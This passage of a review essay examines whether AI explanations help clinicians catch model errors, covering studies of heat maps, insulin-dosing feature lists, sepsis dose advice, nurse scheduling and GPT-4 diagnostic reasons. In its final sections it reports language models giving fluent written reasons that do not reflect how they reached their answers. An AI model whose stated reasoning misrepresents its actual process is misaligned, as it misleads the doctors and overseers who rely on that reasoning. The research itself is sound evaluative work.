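3. The heat map is accurate, so the fault lies in the model.
4. The rating therefore says nothing about this patient's lungs, and I should make the diagnosis without it.

Someone who fails at any step is left with a confident rating and no reason to doubt it. The trial recorded participants' diagnoses but not their reasoning, so we cannot tell which step they failed at. The participants treat patients rather than read X-rays for a living, so some may not have recognised what the heat map was highlighting. The last step is also easy to get wrong, because an 80-year-old with respiratory failure may well have pneumonia even if the model's rating is worthless.

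The third step is harder than it looks, because heat maps often highlight the wrong place. In the mammogram test described earlier, their hottest point fell outside the lesion in about 60 to 70 percent of cases. In an invented example, a doctor thinks that one rating in ten depends on a shortcut, and the heat map highlights an irrelevant area for 95 percent of those ratings and 60 percent of sound ones. When she sees an irrelevant area highlighted, she should raise her estimate that the rating depends on a shortcut from 10 percent to only 15 percent. If heat maps highlighted irrelevant areas for just 5 percent of sound ratings, she should raise it to 68 percent. A doctor who has seen many bad heat maps may therefore be right to give little weight to another one.

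A clinician who completed all four steps would still know only that bone had influenced one rating. She would have to compare patients of different ages to discover that the model was responding to age, but each clinician saw only three biased cases. Without that comparison, she could reject the rating but not predict how the model would rate other patients.

Engineers face a similar problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues planted artificial shortcuts in training images, so they knew what the resulting models relied on. They then tested three kinds of explanation: heat maps, measures of how much a model uses a named concept, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced an output. These methods were ineffective at exposing a shortcut to someone who did not already know what to look for, especially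 if the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps could also suggest a shortcut in a model that did not use one. The clinicians in Jabbour's trial had an easier task, since their heat map was chosen to make the fault obvious, but they still gained little from it.

The argument from expert use depends on experts learning true information about a model from its explanations. In this trial the explanations contained this information, and if the clinicians had used it well, their accuracy should have stayed near 73 percent.

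### False explanations for sound advice

An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is good. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The model uses records such as earlier blood sugar readings and doses. The doctor can open a list of the ten items that most influenced the recommendation, some of which are single factors and others pairs of factors that matter in combination.

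Eight doctors worked through 40 cases, and the researchers compared their doses with those of three specialists. The doctors' average error was 1.14 units of insulin when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the model's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation could be due to chance. For ten cases, the researchers then turned the explanations into nonsense by shuffling the factors and their contributions, and had experts check that none of the resulting items could make sense even in an unusual patient. They did not change the recommended doses or tell the doctors that the explanations had been altered.

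With shuffled lists, the software helped less and in some cases did harm, especially for the four doctors with only one to three years of experience. A doctor who saw that the list was nonsense could have ignored it and done as well as with the dose alone. The doctors were evidently reading the explanations. A shuffled list takes as long to read as a real one, so extra time on the case can't explain the whole effect of the real ones. This supports the premise that an explanation's content matters.

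It is less clear how the doctors interpreted the false content. Some may have believed it and adjusted the dose accordingly, while others may have found it absurd, decided the model was broken and rejected a good dose. Rejecting the model's advice would have been right for the biased pneumonia ratings, but here it would have made the prescription worse. He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combines dose accuracy with the doctor's confidence, so a lower score could also mean that a doctor had simply become less confident. The study included only eight doctors and ten cases, so its result is no more than a warning.

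The genuine explanations in this study have a different weakness, which is that the researchers constrained them to agree with medical knowledge after three specialists reviewed early versions. In one case, a patient's blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 millimoles per litre and his pre-lunch insulin dose had been halved. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the next recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. With the constraints, the explanation showed it raising the dose.

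But the constraints changed the explanation, not the model. If the model did recommend less insulin in response to those readings, the original explanation had exposed a fault and the correction hid it. If the original explanation was inaccurate, the correction improved it. Medical knowledge alone cannot settle which happened, because it covers what a good model should do, not what this one does. He and colleagues also tested which inputs mattered most to the model overall and found a broadly similar pattern, but that does not verify the explanation of a single dose. After the revision, the ten listed items covered 80.6 percent of the factors that specialists considered most important, up from 58.6 percent. But specialists cannot use an explanation that always agrees with them to detect when the model does something medically absurd.

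### Dangerous doses in intensive care

Doctors were much better at rejecting bad advice in a simulation reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The 38 intensive-care doctors worked in a mock hospital room with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The doctors first chose rates for intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a recommendation on a screen and could change their rates.

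The researchers invented the recommendations and made two of the six dangerous. One dangerous recommendation was to sharply increase the blood-pressure drug for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Four explanations appeared beside each recommendation: how much higher the software rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted effect of the dose on the patient's short-term risk of death, the five most influential inputs, and the three most influential training cases.

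The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommendation if the software were about to carry it out automatically. The doctors would have stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 percent counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29 percent of the safe ones. Because safe recommendations were twice as common, about four in ten of the recommendations they would have stopped were safe.

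It is hard to say how much the explanations contributed, because every doctor saw them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, looked for evidence in the gaze of the 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data. The doctors' eyes settled on the software's screen an average of 962 times with unsafe advice and 704 times with safe advice. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the difference for the whole screen almost entirely to the recommendation and conclude that the explanations did not appear to protect the doctors from unsafe advice.

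The data do not support a conclusion that strong. When the advice was unsafe, the doctors looked at the explanations about 25 percent more often and at the screen as a whole 37 percent more often. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. The study therefore does not show whether doctors turned to the explanations when something looked wrong.

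A simpler explanation is that the doctors caught the unsafe doses by seeing that they were far from the doses they had just chosen themselves. Festor and colleagues also found that the doctors did not look more at the chart or monitor after unsafe advice than after safe advice, which fits this explanation. A doctor who compares doses in this way can protect the patient without knowing anything about how the software reached its answer.

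Her opinion of the explanations would not reveal this. Nagendran and colleagues asked the doctors to rate how useful the explanations had been, and the average rating was 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The ratings did not correlate with how often the doctors looked at the explanations. In an earlier prescribing experiment, the same group found that doctors' usefulness ratings were a poor guide to what the doctors did.

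Doctors who would stop a recommendation may still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as the share of the gap between the doctor's first dose and the recommended dose that her final dose closed:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

For example, a doctor who plans to give 0.20 units, sees a recommendation of 0.60 and settles on 0.24 has moved a tenth of the way towards the recommendation. The researchers found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe recommendations. An extreme recommendation can therefore change a doctor's dose more in absolute terms than a moderate one, even if she would refuse to let the software act on that recommendation.

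### Formats, training and realism

Someone who still expects explanations to expose errors could blame the heat map, because it shows a location and leaves the clinician to work out what it means. The neurosurgeons described earlier had the same difficulty. A sentence saying that the model had rated pneumonia likely because of bone density would have taken the clinician through the first two steps of the reasoning.

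Other formats have not clearly done better when the model is wrong. The named features in the 2024 melanoma study did not visibly reduce dermatologists' agreement with wrong diagnoses. The doctors in the insulin study read lists of factors and did worse when the lists were false. Counterfactual images remain promising, but the strongest evidence Ud Din and colleagues found for them comes from non-experts' answers to questionnaires.

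Some studies cannot test whether explanations help experts notice a model's errors, because the model never errs. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, gave participants only correct advice, so anyone who followed it blindly would have done perfectly. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues that trust ratings and final decisions cannot show whether people went back to the original evidence, and uses eye tracking to study this in chest X-ray reading. A doctor who goes back to the X-ray has a chance to catch an error, but may still agree with the model. The complaint about heat maps is therefore reasonable, but there is little evidence that another format works better.

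Training is another possible remedy. Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that other clinicians might have understood the heat maps better than their participants, whose median age was 34. In the insulin study, the more experienced doctors coped better with false explanations, but there were only four of them, and their experience was in diabetes rather than in reading explanations. None of these experiments compared people trained to interpret explanations with people who were not, so whether training would help remains untested.

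European law has become less demanding about training. The AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires them only to take measures that support the development of that knowledge. The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias remains, but awareness may not be enough, because a clinician who knows about automation bias may still not recognise that a heat map is highlighting bone. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticises the law for concentrating on the makers of AI systems and paying too little attention to how design and working conditions cause over-reliance.

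The objection that vignettes don't reflect real practice has more support. Jabbour's participants answered a web survey, where a mistake harmed nobody, whereas the intensive-care doctors worked beside a mannequin and caught most of the dangerous advice. But the two experiments also used different kinds of error. A high pneumonia rating for an 80-year-old looks reasonable, so it is harder to spot than a huge overdose, which any intensive-care doctor would recognize as wrong. Festor and colleagues warn that their extreme doses may have overstated the doctors' ability to stop unsafe advice.

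The simulation therefore gives some reassurance about glaring errors, which doctors can catch with their own medical knowledge, but little about hidden errors, for which they might need an explanation. The doctors were also under no time pressure, and by the FDA's reasoning, people rely on automated advice even more when they have to act quickly.

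## Why do explanations raise trust?

In the 2024 melanoma experiment, explanations raised clinicians' trust in the model by about 17 percent but did little to improve their diagnoses. Trust can rise without better decisions because readers respond to qualities of an explanation that are unrelated to its truth. They may be reassured by getting any reason at all, find that it matches what they already believe, feel that they understand more than they do, or overlook what is missing because there is so much detail.

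### Reasons that reassure

An explanation can be phrased as a reason but have no useful content, as in "we recommend this dose because it is the best dose for the patient". Psychologists call such explanations placebic because, like placebos, they can still have an effect.

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, suspected a similar effect in a study of 16 hospital staff. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who draw up shift plans, and four were nurses. The software suggested changes to a schedule, such as giving a nurse a day off instead of an early shift. Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions that came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six that came without one.

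Participants who found the software easier to understand also trusted it more, with a strong correlation of 0.71. But adding reasons to its suggestions did not significantly raise their trust ratings. Their acceptance of suggestions and their confidence also changed little. They accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and rated their confidence at 5.75 with reasons and 5.69 without on a seven-point scale. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the reasons created trust. It may only mean that people who like software rate everything about it highly.

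Where participants looked is a better clue to why explanations raise trust. When the screen showed reasons for the suggestions, the typical share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8 to 23.7 percent, while the share spent on the schedule fell from 71.2 to 63.5 percent. A planner would use the schedule to check whether a shift really has too many staff. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that participants took the reasons as reassurance and did not evaluate them as evidence.

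That is plausible for experienced planners in a hurry, but the gaze data also fit the more favourable possibility that reasons make checking faster. A planner who knows that a suggestion is about overstaffing can look straight at the relevant shift. The reasons were also accurate, since each named the problem that the change would reduce most. The suggestions came from written rules, not a learned model. To show that reasons replace checking, the researchers would have needed to test whether participants accepted more bad suggestions when given a reason.

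### Explanations that match what experts know

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can tell a plausible explanation from a faithful one when they have the information to do so. Twenty-two doctors and 22 computer science students judged invented image models, all supposedly 97 percent accurate. One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on X-rays. For each X-ray, participants saw the region that had supposedly influenced the model and a score from 0 to 1 for how faithfully this explanation described the model. The researchers had taught them how to read the score.

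The highlighted region was either where a doctor would look or somewhere irrelevant, and the score was either very high or very low. Participants then said whether they would recommend the model. The doctors' answers depended on the region. They tended to recommend a model when the highlight fell on the diseased part of the lung, even when a score of around 0.05 meant the highlight revealed almost nothing about the model.

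This behaviour is partly sensible, because a doctor should reject a model if a faithful explanation shows that it relies on an irrelevant region. But an unfaithful explanation is no evidence for or against the model, and the doctors treated it as evidence anyway. A doctor using real software would be in a worse position, because researchers seldom measure faithfulness and she would usually have only the highlighted region to judge by. The insulin software described earlier is dangerous because its designers constrained its explanations to agree with medical knowledge, so they could raise a doctor's trust even if they were unfaithful.

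The students had no medical knowledge to compare the highlights with, and their trust tended to follow the score. The students, but not the doctors, were then taught to tell male monarch butterflies from females. Now the students judged models by the highlighted region, and the doctors' trust tended to follow the score. Relying on the highlighted region therefore seems to come from knowing a subject, not from medical training, so judges and other professionals may well do the same.

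The evidence about laypeople is weaker than the evidence about experts. Han and colleagues analysed only the laypeople who had misclassified all four images in a task. Someone guessing between two answers would get all four wrong one time in 16, so the group may have been very small. Not all of the lay results were statistically significant, although the paper's threshold may be part of the reason. The paper gives the threshold as 0.0001, but its formula, 0.05 divided by 36 tests, comes to about 0.0014.

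### The feeling of understanding

Most people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they measured it. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

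Participants rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't fully explain it. Later researchers found this illusion of understanding in experts as well as novices.

People may confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how radio waves carry sound. Similarly, a doctor who has learned what the colours on a heat map stand for may feel that she knows how the model reads X-rays.

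Scientists may be vulnerable too. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people think they know things they could easily look up with a search engine or an AI system, and that they may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one if they respect its source. Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that AI tools could lead researchers to believe they understand more about the world than they do. Both works make arguments about what could happen, and neither measures scientists using a model.

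Lay users of AI explanations misjudge their own understanding. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 438 people charts explaining a model's loan decisions, then asked them how well they understood the model and tested them on what the charts showed. People who rated their understanding higher did slightly better on the test, but the correlation was only 0.33, so the ratings accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in scores.

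Many studies of explanations measure only whether people feel they understand. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 lay participants seven heat maps, factor charts and similar graphics, with and without a caption written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Participants rated their agreement with "I understand how the model works" and their trust in the model's prediction on five-point scales. With captions, average ratings rose from 3.61 to 3.96 for understanding and from 3.76 to 4.01 for trust. The gains were similar among the 75 participants who passed all three attention and honesty checks.

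Participants whose sense of understanding rose most also tended to gain the most trust, and the rise in perceived understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust. But participants gave both ratings together, so a pleasant, fluent caption could have raised both. Truss and colleagues did not test what participants had learned, so they acknowledge that the captions may have created an illusion of understanding.

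One caption shows how a feeling of understanding could arise. It accompanied a heat map of a circuit board with a suspected defect, and ended with the finding that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. That finding is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't help readers understand how the system finds defects. Even so, perceived understanding rose by 0.53 points for this image, more than for any other. The rest of the caption was about how to read the colours, and that may have caused the increase.

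Rozenblit and Keil's procedure would be a simple way to check the captions' effect. Participants could write down how the model reaches its decisions and then rate their understanding again. If the captions taught them something, more of the gain should remain.

### Accurate but irrelevant detail

An explanation can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. Its only rule was that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. The model's 93.7 percent accuracy sounds impressive, but it is lower than the 94.8 percent accuracy of predicting that everyone would pass.

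The researchers asked 83 lay participants, recruited online, whether each of eight candidates would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other characteristics, and short profiles of similar candidates with their real exam results. These additions were accurate, but they wrongly implied that the model used grades and test scores.

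| | All the detail | Less detail |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Agreed when the model was wrong | 89.3% | 75.3% |

People who saw all the information reported more trust than those who saw the least. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a possible problem with race or gender, a higher proportion than in the other two groups. Nobody in any group worked out the whole rule, and only three people worked out part of it.

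The experiment shows that people can mistake a large amount of information for the information they need. It doesn't show that they overlook discrimination when an explanation reveals it, because no participant saw the full rule. A law professor might find it suspicious that a candidate's grades made no difference, but she would have to compare several candidates to notice, and a professional who sees one case at a time has little chance to do that. Experts would also need to know what was missing, and explanations that leave out race have made a discriminatory bail model look acceptable too.

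### Comprehension can lower trust

Explanations do not always raise trust, so a rise in trust may reveal something about the model. Kaufman and colleagues found that people who understood the charts better trusted the loan model less, with a correlation of −0.28. The model was biased, approving loans for 24 percent of men and 1.4 percent of women in a test set. People who read the charts correctly were more likely to notice this, and those who noticed it trusted the model less.

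The researchers then ran three experiments to test cause and effect, bringing the total to 818 participants, almost none of them experts in machine learning. They report the results in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores typically vary.

- Adding exact figures to a chart that had left people to infer the size of each effect raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and lowered trust by 0.26.
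- Replacing the model with a fairer one raised trust by 0.44, with almost no change in comprehension.
- Showing the biased model with extra charts, instead of in a simplified display, raised trust by 0.20. Participants noticed less bias but understood the charts almost equally well.

The first two results are encouraging because trust changed in the direction the facts justified. The third supports Correll's finding that extra material can conceal a fault. Trust can therefore rise because designers improved the model or because they made its faults harder to see, and researchers can't use a trust questionnaire to tell which happened.

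These experiments tested only a limited kind of comprehension. For the applicant on the screen, participants had to say what the model had decided, which factor mattered most and which factors pushed towards approval. They did not have to predict the model's decision on a new applicant, so they could score well by reading the chart without understanding the model in the sense used here.

Self-interest also influenced trust. Participants trusted the model 1.26 standard deviations more if they thought it would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one. This difference was several times larger than the effect of any change to the charts.

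Professionals may not always catch a fault as these lay participants did. Most adults know that a bank should not favour men, so a chart showing the effect of sex is enough to alert them. The clinicians in the JAMA trial had to realise that bone density was irrelevant to pneumonia, and highlighting it did little to help them.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy for overtrust is to make people commit to an answer before they see the model's. This is a "cognitive forcing" design, which interrupts quick agreement and makes people think. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared this and two other forcing designs with ordinary explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) report in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that the forcing designs reduced overtrust more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less. A hospital that chose software by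 staff satisfaction ratings might therefore reject the safer version.

Spillner's own experiment shows how much overtrust can remain. In it, 283 lay participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw a model's prediction, and then made a final decision. Some also saw an explanation in the form of coloured highlights, a bar chart or text. The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer when it differed from theirs.

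| Participants | Switched when the model was right | Switched when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| Text explanation, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Text explanation, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |

Written explanations persuaded people without AI experience to switch to the model's answer about three-quarters of the time, whether the model was right or wrong. In this group, the explanations made the model more convincing without helping people judge when to believe it. The comparison is only descriptive because the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance.

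The first row also shows the opposite error. When participants were wrong and the model was right, they kept their own answer 52 percent of the time. They were also less willing to switch if they had spent longer on their first decision, perhaps because they had become attached to it. Making people think first could therefore reduce overtrust but also lead them to reject more good advice.

The two errors have to be weighed together. Participants switched in 42.9 percent of all disagreements, which implies that the model was right in about 64 percent of them. With the switching rates in the first row, participants' final answers would be right in about 54 percent of disagreements:

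0.64 × 0.48 + 0.36 × 0.66 ≈ 0.54

Suppose a remedy halved both switching rates, to 24 and 17 percent. Overtrust would fall by half, but people would then be right in only about 45 percent of disagreements:

0.64 × 0.24 + 0.36 × 0.83 ≈ 0.45

They would have been right more often, 64 percent of the time, if they had always copied the model. A remedy improves decisions here only if it reduces switches to wrong answers much more than switches to right ones.

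Professionals may be even more attached to their first answers. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study also decided before seeing the advice, and they rarely switched even when the model was right and they were wrong. That study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it can't show that deciding first made them reluctant to switch. But Spillner and colleagues cite a study of clinical imaging by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in which people who decided first were less likely to agree with the model.

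Deciding first has another drawback when the person and the model agree. Participants in Spillner's study spent about half as long on their final decision when the model confirmed their answer. In one such case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong option, and 87 percent did not follow it. They concede that they hid it too well, and some people may have read it and ignored it. Still, a doctor who has made the same mistake as the model has little reason to read the explanation that might reveal it.

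### Easier checks and evidence for both sides

People may skip an explanation because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this with lay people solving mazes and found that explanations reduced overtrust when they made checking the model's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations help people make better decisions only if they let people verify the answer.

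A line drawn through a maze is easy to verify because anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. A heat map on an X-ray is harder to verify because the doctor still has to decide whether the highlighted shadow is pneumonia, which was the original question. Explanations that are easy to check could prevent errors without increasing anyone's understanding of the model, since a correct path through a maze does not reveal how the program found it.

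Software can also warn users when the model is unsure, so they know which answers to check. Rollwagen and colleagues tried this with the hospital planners by drawing a band around each staffing forecast, wider when the forecast was less certain. Many participants looked at the band's height instead of its width, even after reading a note explaining it. Their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. A drop in confidence is useful if it makes people check doubtful forecasts, but these participants often couldn't tell which forecasts were doubtful. The format may be the problem, since Cao and colleagues found that people relied on a skin cancer model more appropriately when they saw its uncertainty as a frequency.

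Miller (2023) proposes a larger change, in which the software shows the expert the evidence for and against each answer she is considering but recommends none of them. A doctor who suspects pneumonia would see which findings support it and which point to heart failure. She would have no recommendation to accept, and she would have to weigh evidence that contradicts her first idea, which might counter the habit that Han and colleagues found in experts.

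This design would take more of a doctor's time and withhold the model's answer, the part of the software that has helped most. If a model is usually more accurate than the doctor, hiding its answer could cause more misdiagnoses than it prevents.

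## Do the written reasons of language models help?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar systems, can give doctors a more familiar explanation than a heat map. A radiologist can upload a scan with a short description of the patient and receive a diagnosis with a paragraph of reasons in ordinary medical English. The text names the finding and gives its medical significance, so she doesn't have to work out what a coloured patch means.

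Software calculates a heat map from the model itself, even if badly, whereas a written reason is more output from the same model. The model produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text so far, so reasons that come after the answer cannot have contributed to it. Reasons that come first, in a format called chain of thought, can influence the answer, but they may not, and they may leave out other things that did. A model trained on medical writing can produce a textbook justification for an answer it would have given anyway.

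### A trial with radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 cases each from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The advice came from a February 2024 version of GPT-4, already an old model by the time of the experiment in late 2025, and the researchers did not remove its mistakes.

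They randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. The first worked without AI. The second saw a single diagnosis, with either no explanation or a brief one that mostly repeated the case. The third saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, and the fourth saw step-by-step reasons leading to one diagnosis.

| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | Accuracy of the model alone |
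|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | +5.0 points | 75% |
| Ranked list | +2.5 points | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five |
| Step-by-step reasons | +12.2 points | 80% |

Only the step-by-step reasons produced a statistically significant gain over working without AI. Radiologists who saw them also scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the answer, or about one and a half more cases out of 20, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 14.2. This difference is more than twice the largest gain from explanations in the three main experiments with image models. However, the two groups had only 23 and 24 radiologists, so a few unusually good ones in either group could have changed the result.

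### Did the reasons expose errors?

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists judge when to follow or overrule the model. The next table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's. For the ranked list, only matches with the first diagnosis count.

| Model's diagnosis and explanation | Bare answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
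| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it about equally often whether it gave step-by-step reasons or only an answer. The reasons look protective only in comparison with the ranked list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list seems complete, so doctors stop looking for other diagnoses.

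The quality of the reasons also made little difference. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong than when it was right. When the explanation was wrong, they followed 94.0 percent of correct diagnoses but only 30.4 percent of incorrect ones, so they may have judged the diagnosis mainly from the scan and the patient's description.

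Most of the 7.2-point advantage came from cases that the model got right. With the bare answer, the model was right in 15 of the 20 cases and radiologists followed right diagnoses at most 90.1 percent of the time, so they averaged at most 13.5 correct answers on those cases. With step-by-step reasons, the model was right in 16 cases and radiologists followed right diagnoses at least 90.8 percent of the time, so they averaged at least 14.5. That difference of at least one case in 20 is at least five points, so at most about two points can have come from radiologists correcting the model's mistakes.

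However, the model made few mistakes for participants to correct. It was wrong in four cases when it gave step-by-step reasons and in five when it gave only the answer, and these may not have been the same cases. The trial could easily have missed a modest protective effect.

Spitzer and colleagues also adjusted their results in several ways. The analysis that best supports their findings accounted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Radiologists given step-by-step reasons still did better than those given only the answer (P = 0.016). The estimated effect would raise a 70 percent chance of a correct diagnosis to about 79 percent. This suggests the benefit did not come only from the model's higher accuracy. But the reasons could have helped by making radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses, without helping them spot wrong ones.

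Another analysis kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. The radiologists' accuracy was 89.6 percent with the bare answer, 94.0 percent with step-by-step reasons and 95.8 percent with the ranked list, and the step-by-step reasons had no significant effect. Judging from these percentages, as few as eight cases may have remained. Accuracy was so high that the model was probably right in nearly all of them. As the researchers point out, this analysis excludes cases where the advice could matter more, so it cannot rule out a benefit.

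After adjustment for experience and skills, radiologists given step-by-step reasons did 15.1 points better than those without AI. The paper also reports that they did 7.0 points better than those given only the AI's answer, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.081). But it prints the same figures for a comparison with the group without AI, so it is unclear which comparison they belong to.

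Adjusting for decision time and text length reduced the advantage of the step-by-step reasons to 4.6 points over no AI and 2.5 over the bare answer. Part of the original gain may therefore have come from the extra time and attention that longer advice takes to read. Length cannot explain all of it, though, because the ranked lists were longer on average (about 209 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step reasons) but helped less.

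### Conversational advice and planted errors

Other trials of language-model advice have had mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement in how doctors handled patient care tasks.

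The layout of a model's reasons may affect doctors' trust more than their accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose 40 lung cases each with a conversational system that presented its reasons as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Average trust ranged from 3.02 out of 5 for the table to 4.17 for the highlighted text, but accuracy stayed between 95.5 and 97.3 percent, with no significant difference between formats. The doctors had only three diagnoses to choose from and were nearly always right, so no format could have improved accuracy much. Those who preferred highlighted text said this was partly because it was familiar.

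A trial in Pakistan used harder cases and put deliberate errors in some of the advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out its plan. The 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and all had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's original recommendations, while the other could consult versions with errors planted in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of the doctors in each group consulted them.

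According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the doctors' average reasoning score was 84.9 percent with the original advice and 73.3 percent with the altered advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, scores on those cases dropped by about 28 points. Training evidently did not make the doctors immune to altered advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not show how much the course had helped.

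The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice, not the harm from bad advice. Because no group saw the same errors without the accompanying text, the trial can't show whether fluent reasons made the errors more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this effect plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

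A wrong suggestion from an AI system can badly mislead doctors even without persuasive prose. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When that rating was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

A warning about doubtful answers may help more than better reasons. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating based on the judgments of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent interval 1.4 to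 13.9).

The warnings improved the doctors' work but didn't show how ChatGPT had reached its answers. The warnings might help less in a hospital, where the other models could share ChatGPT's mistakes. In the trial, the researchers had planted the errors, which three unaltered models may detect more easily than mistakes they share.

### Testing written reasons against the model

None of these trials shows whether the written reasons accurately described how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test this by changing a fact in the case and checking whether the answer and the stated reason change together. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, give an example with a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B:

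1. They asked which of four drugs prevents acute mountain sickness. The model chose acetazolamide and gave the reason that it treats and prevents altitude sickness.
2. They changed "acute" to "chronic" and asked again.
3. They checked the answer, which was still acetazolamide.
4. They checked the reason, which still discussed acute mountain sickness, although the question no longer did.

A doctor who read only the second response would have found a fluent justification for treating a different illness.

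Xu and colleagues similarly changed the severity of an illness, the patient's age or sex, and whether a finding was present. In 72.9 percent of cases from the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, neither the answer nor the reasoning reflected the change. An unchanged answer may still be right. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them.

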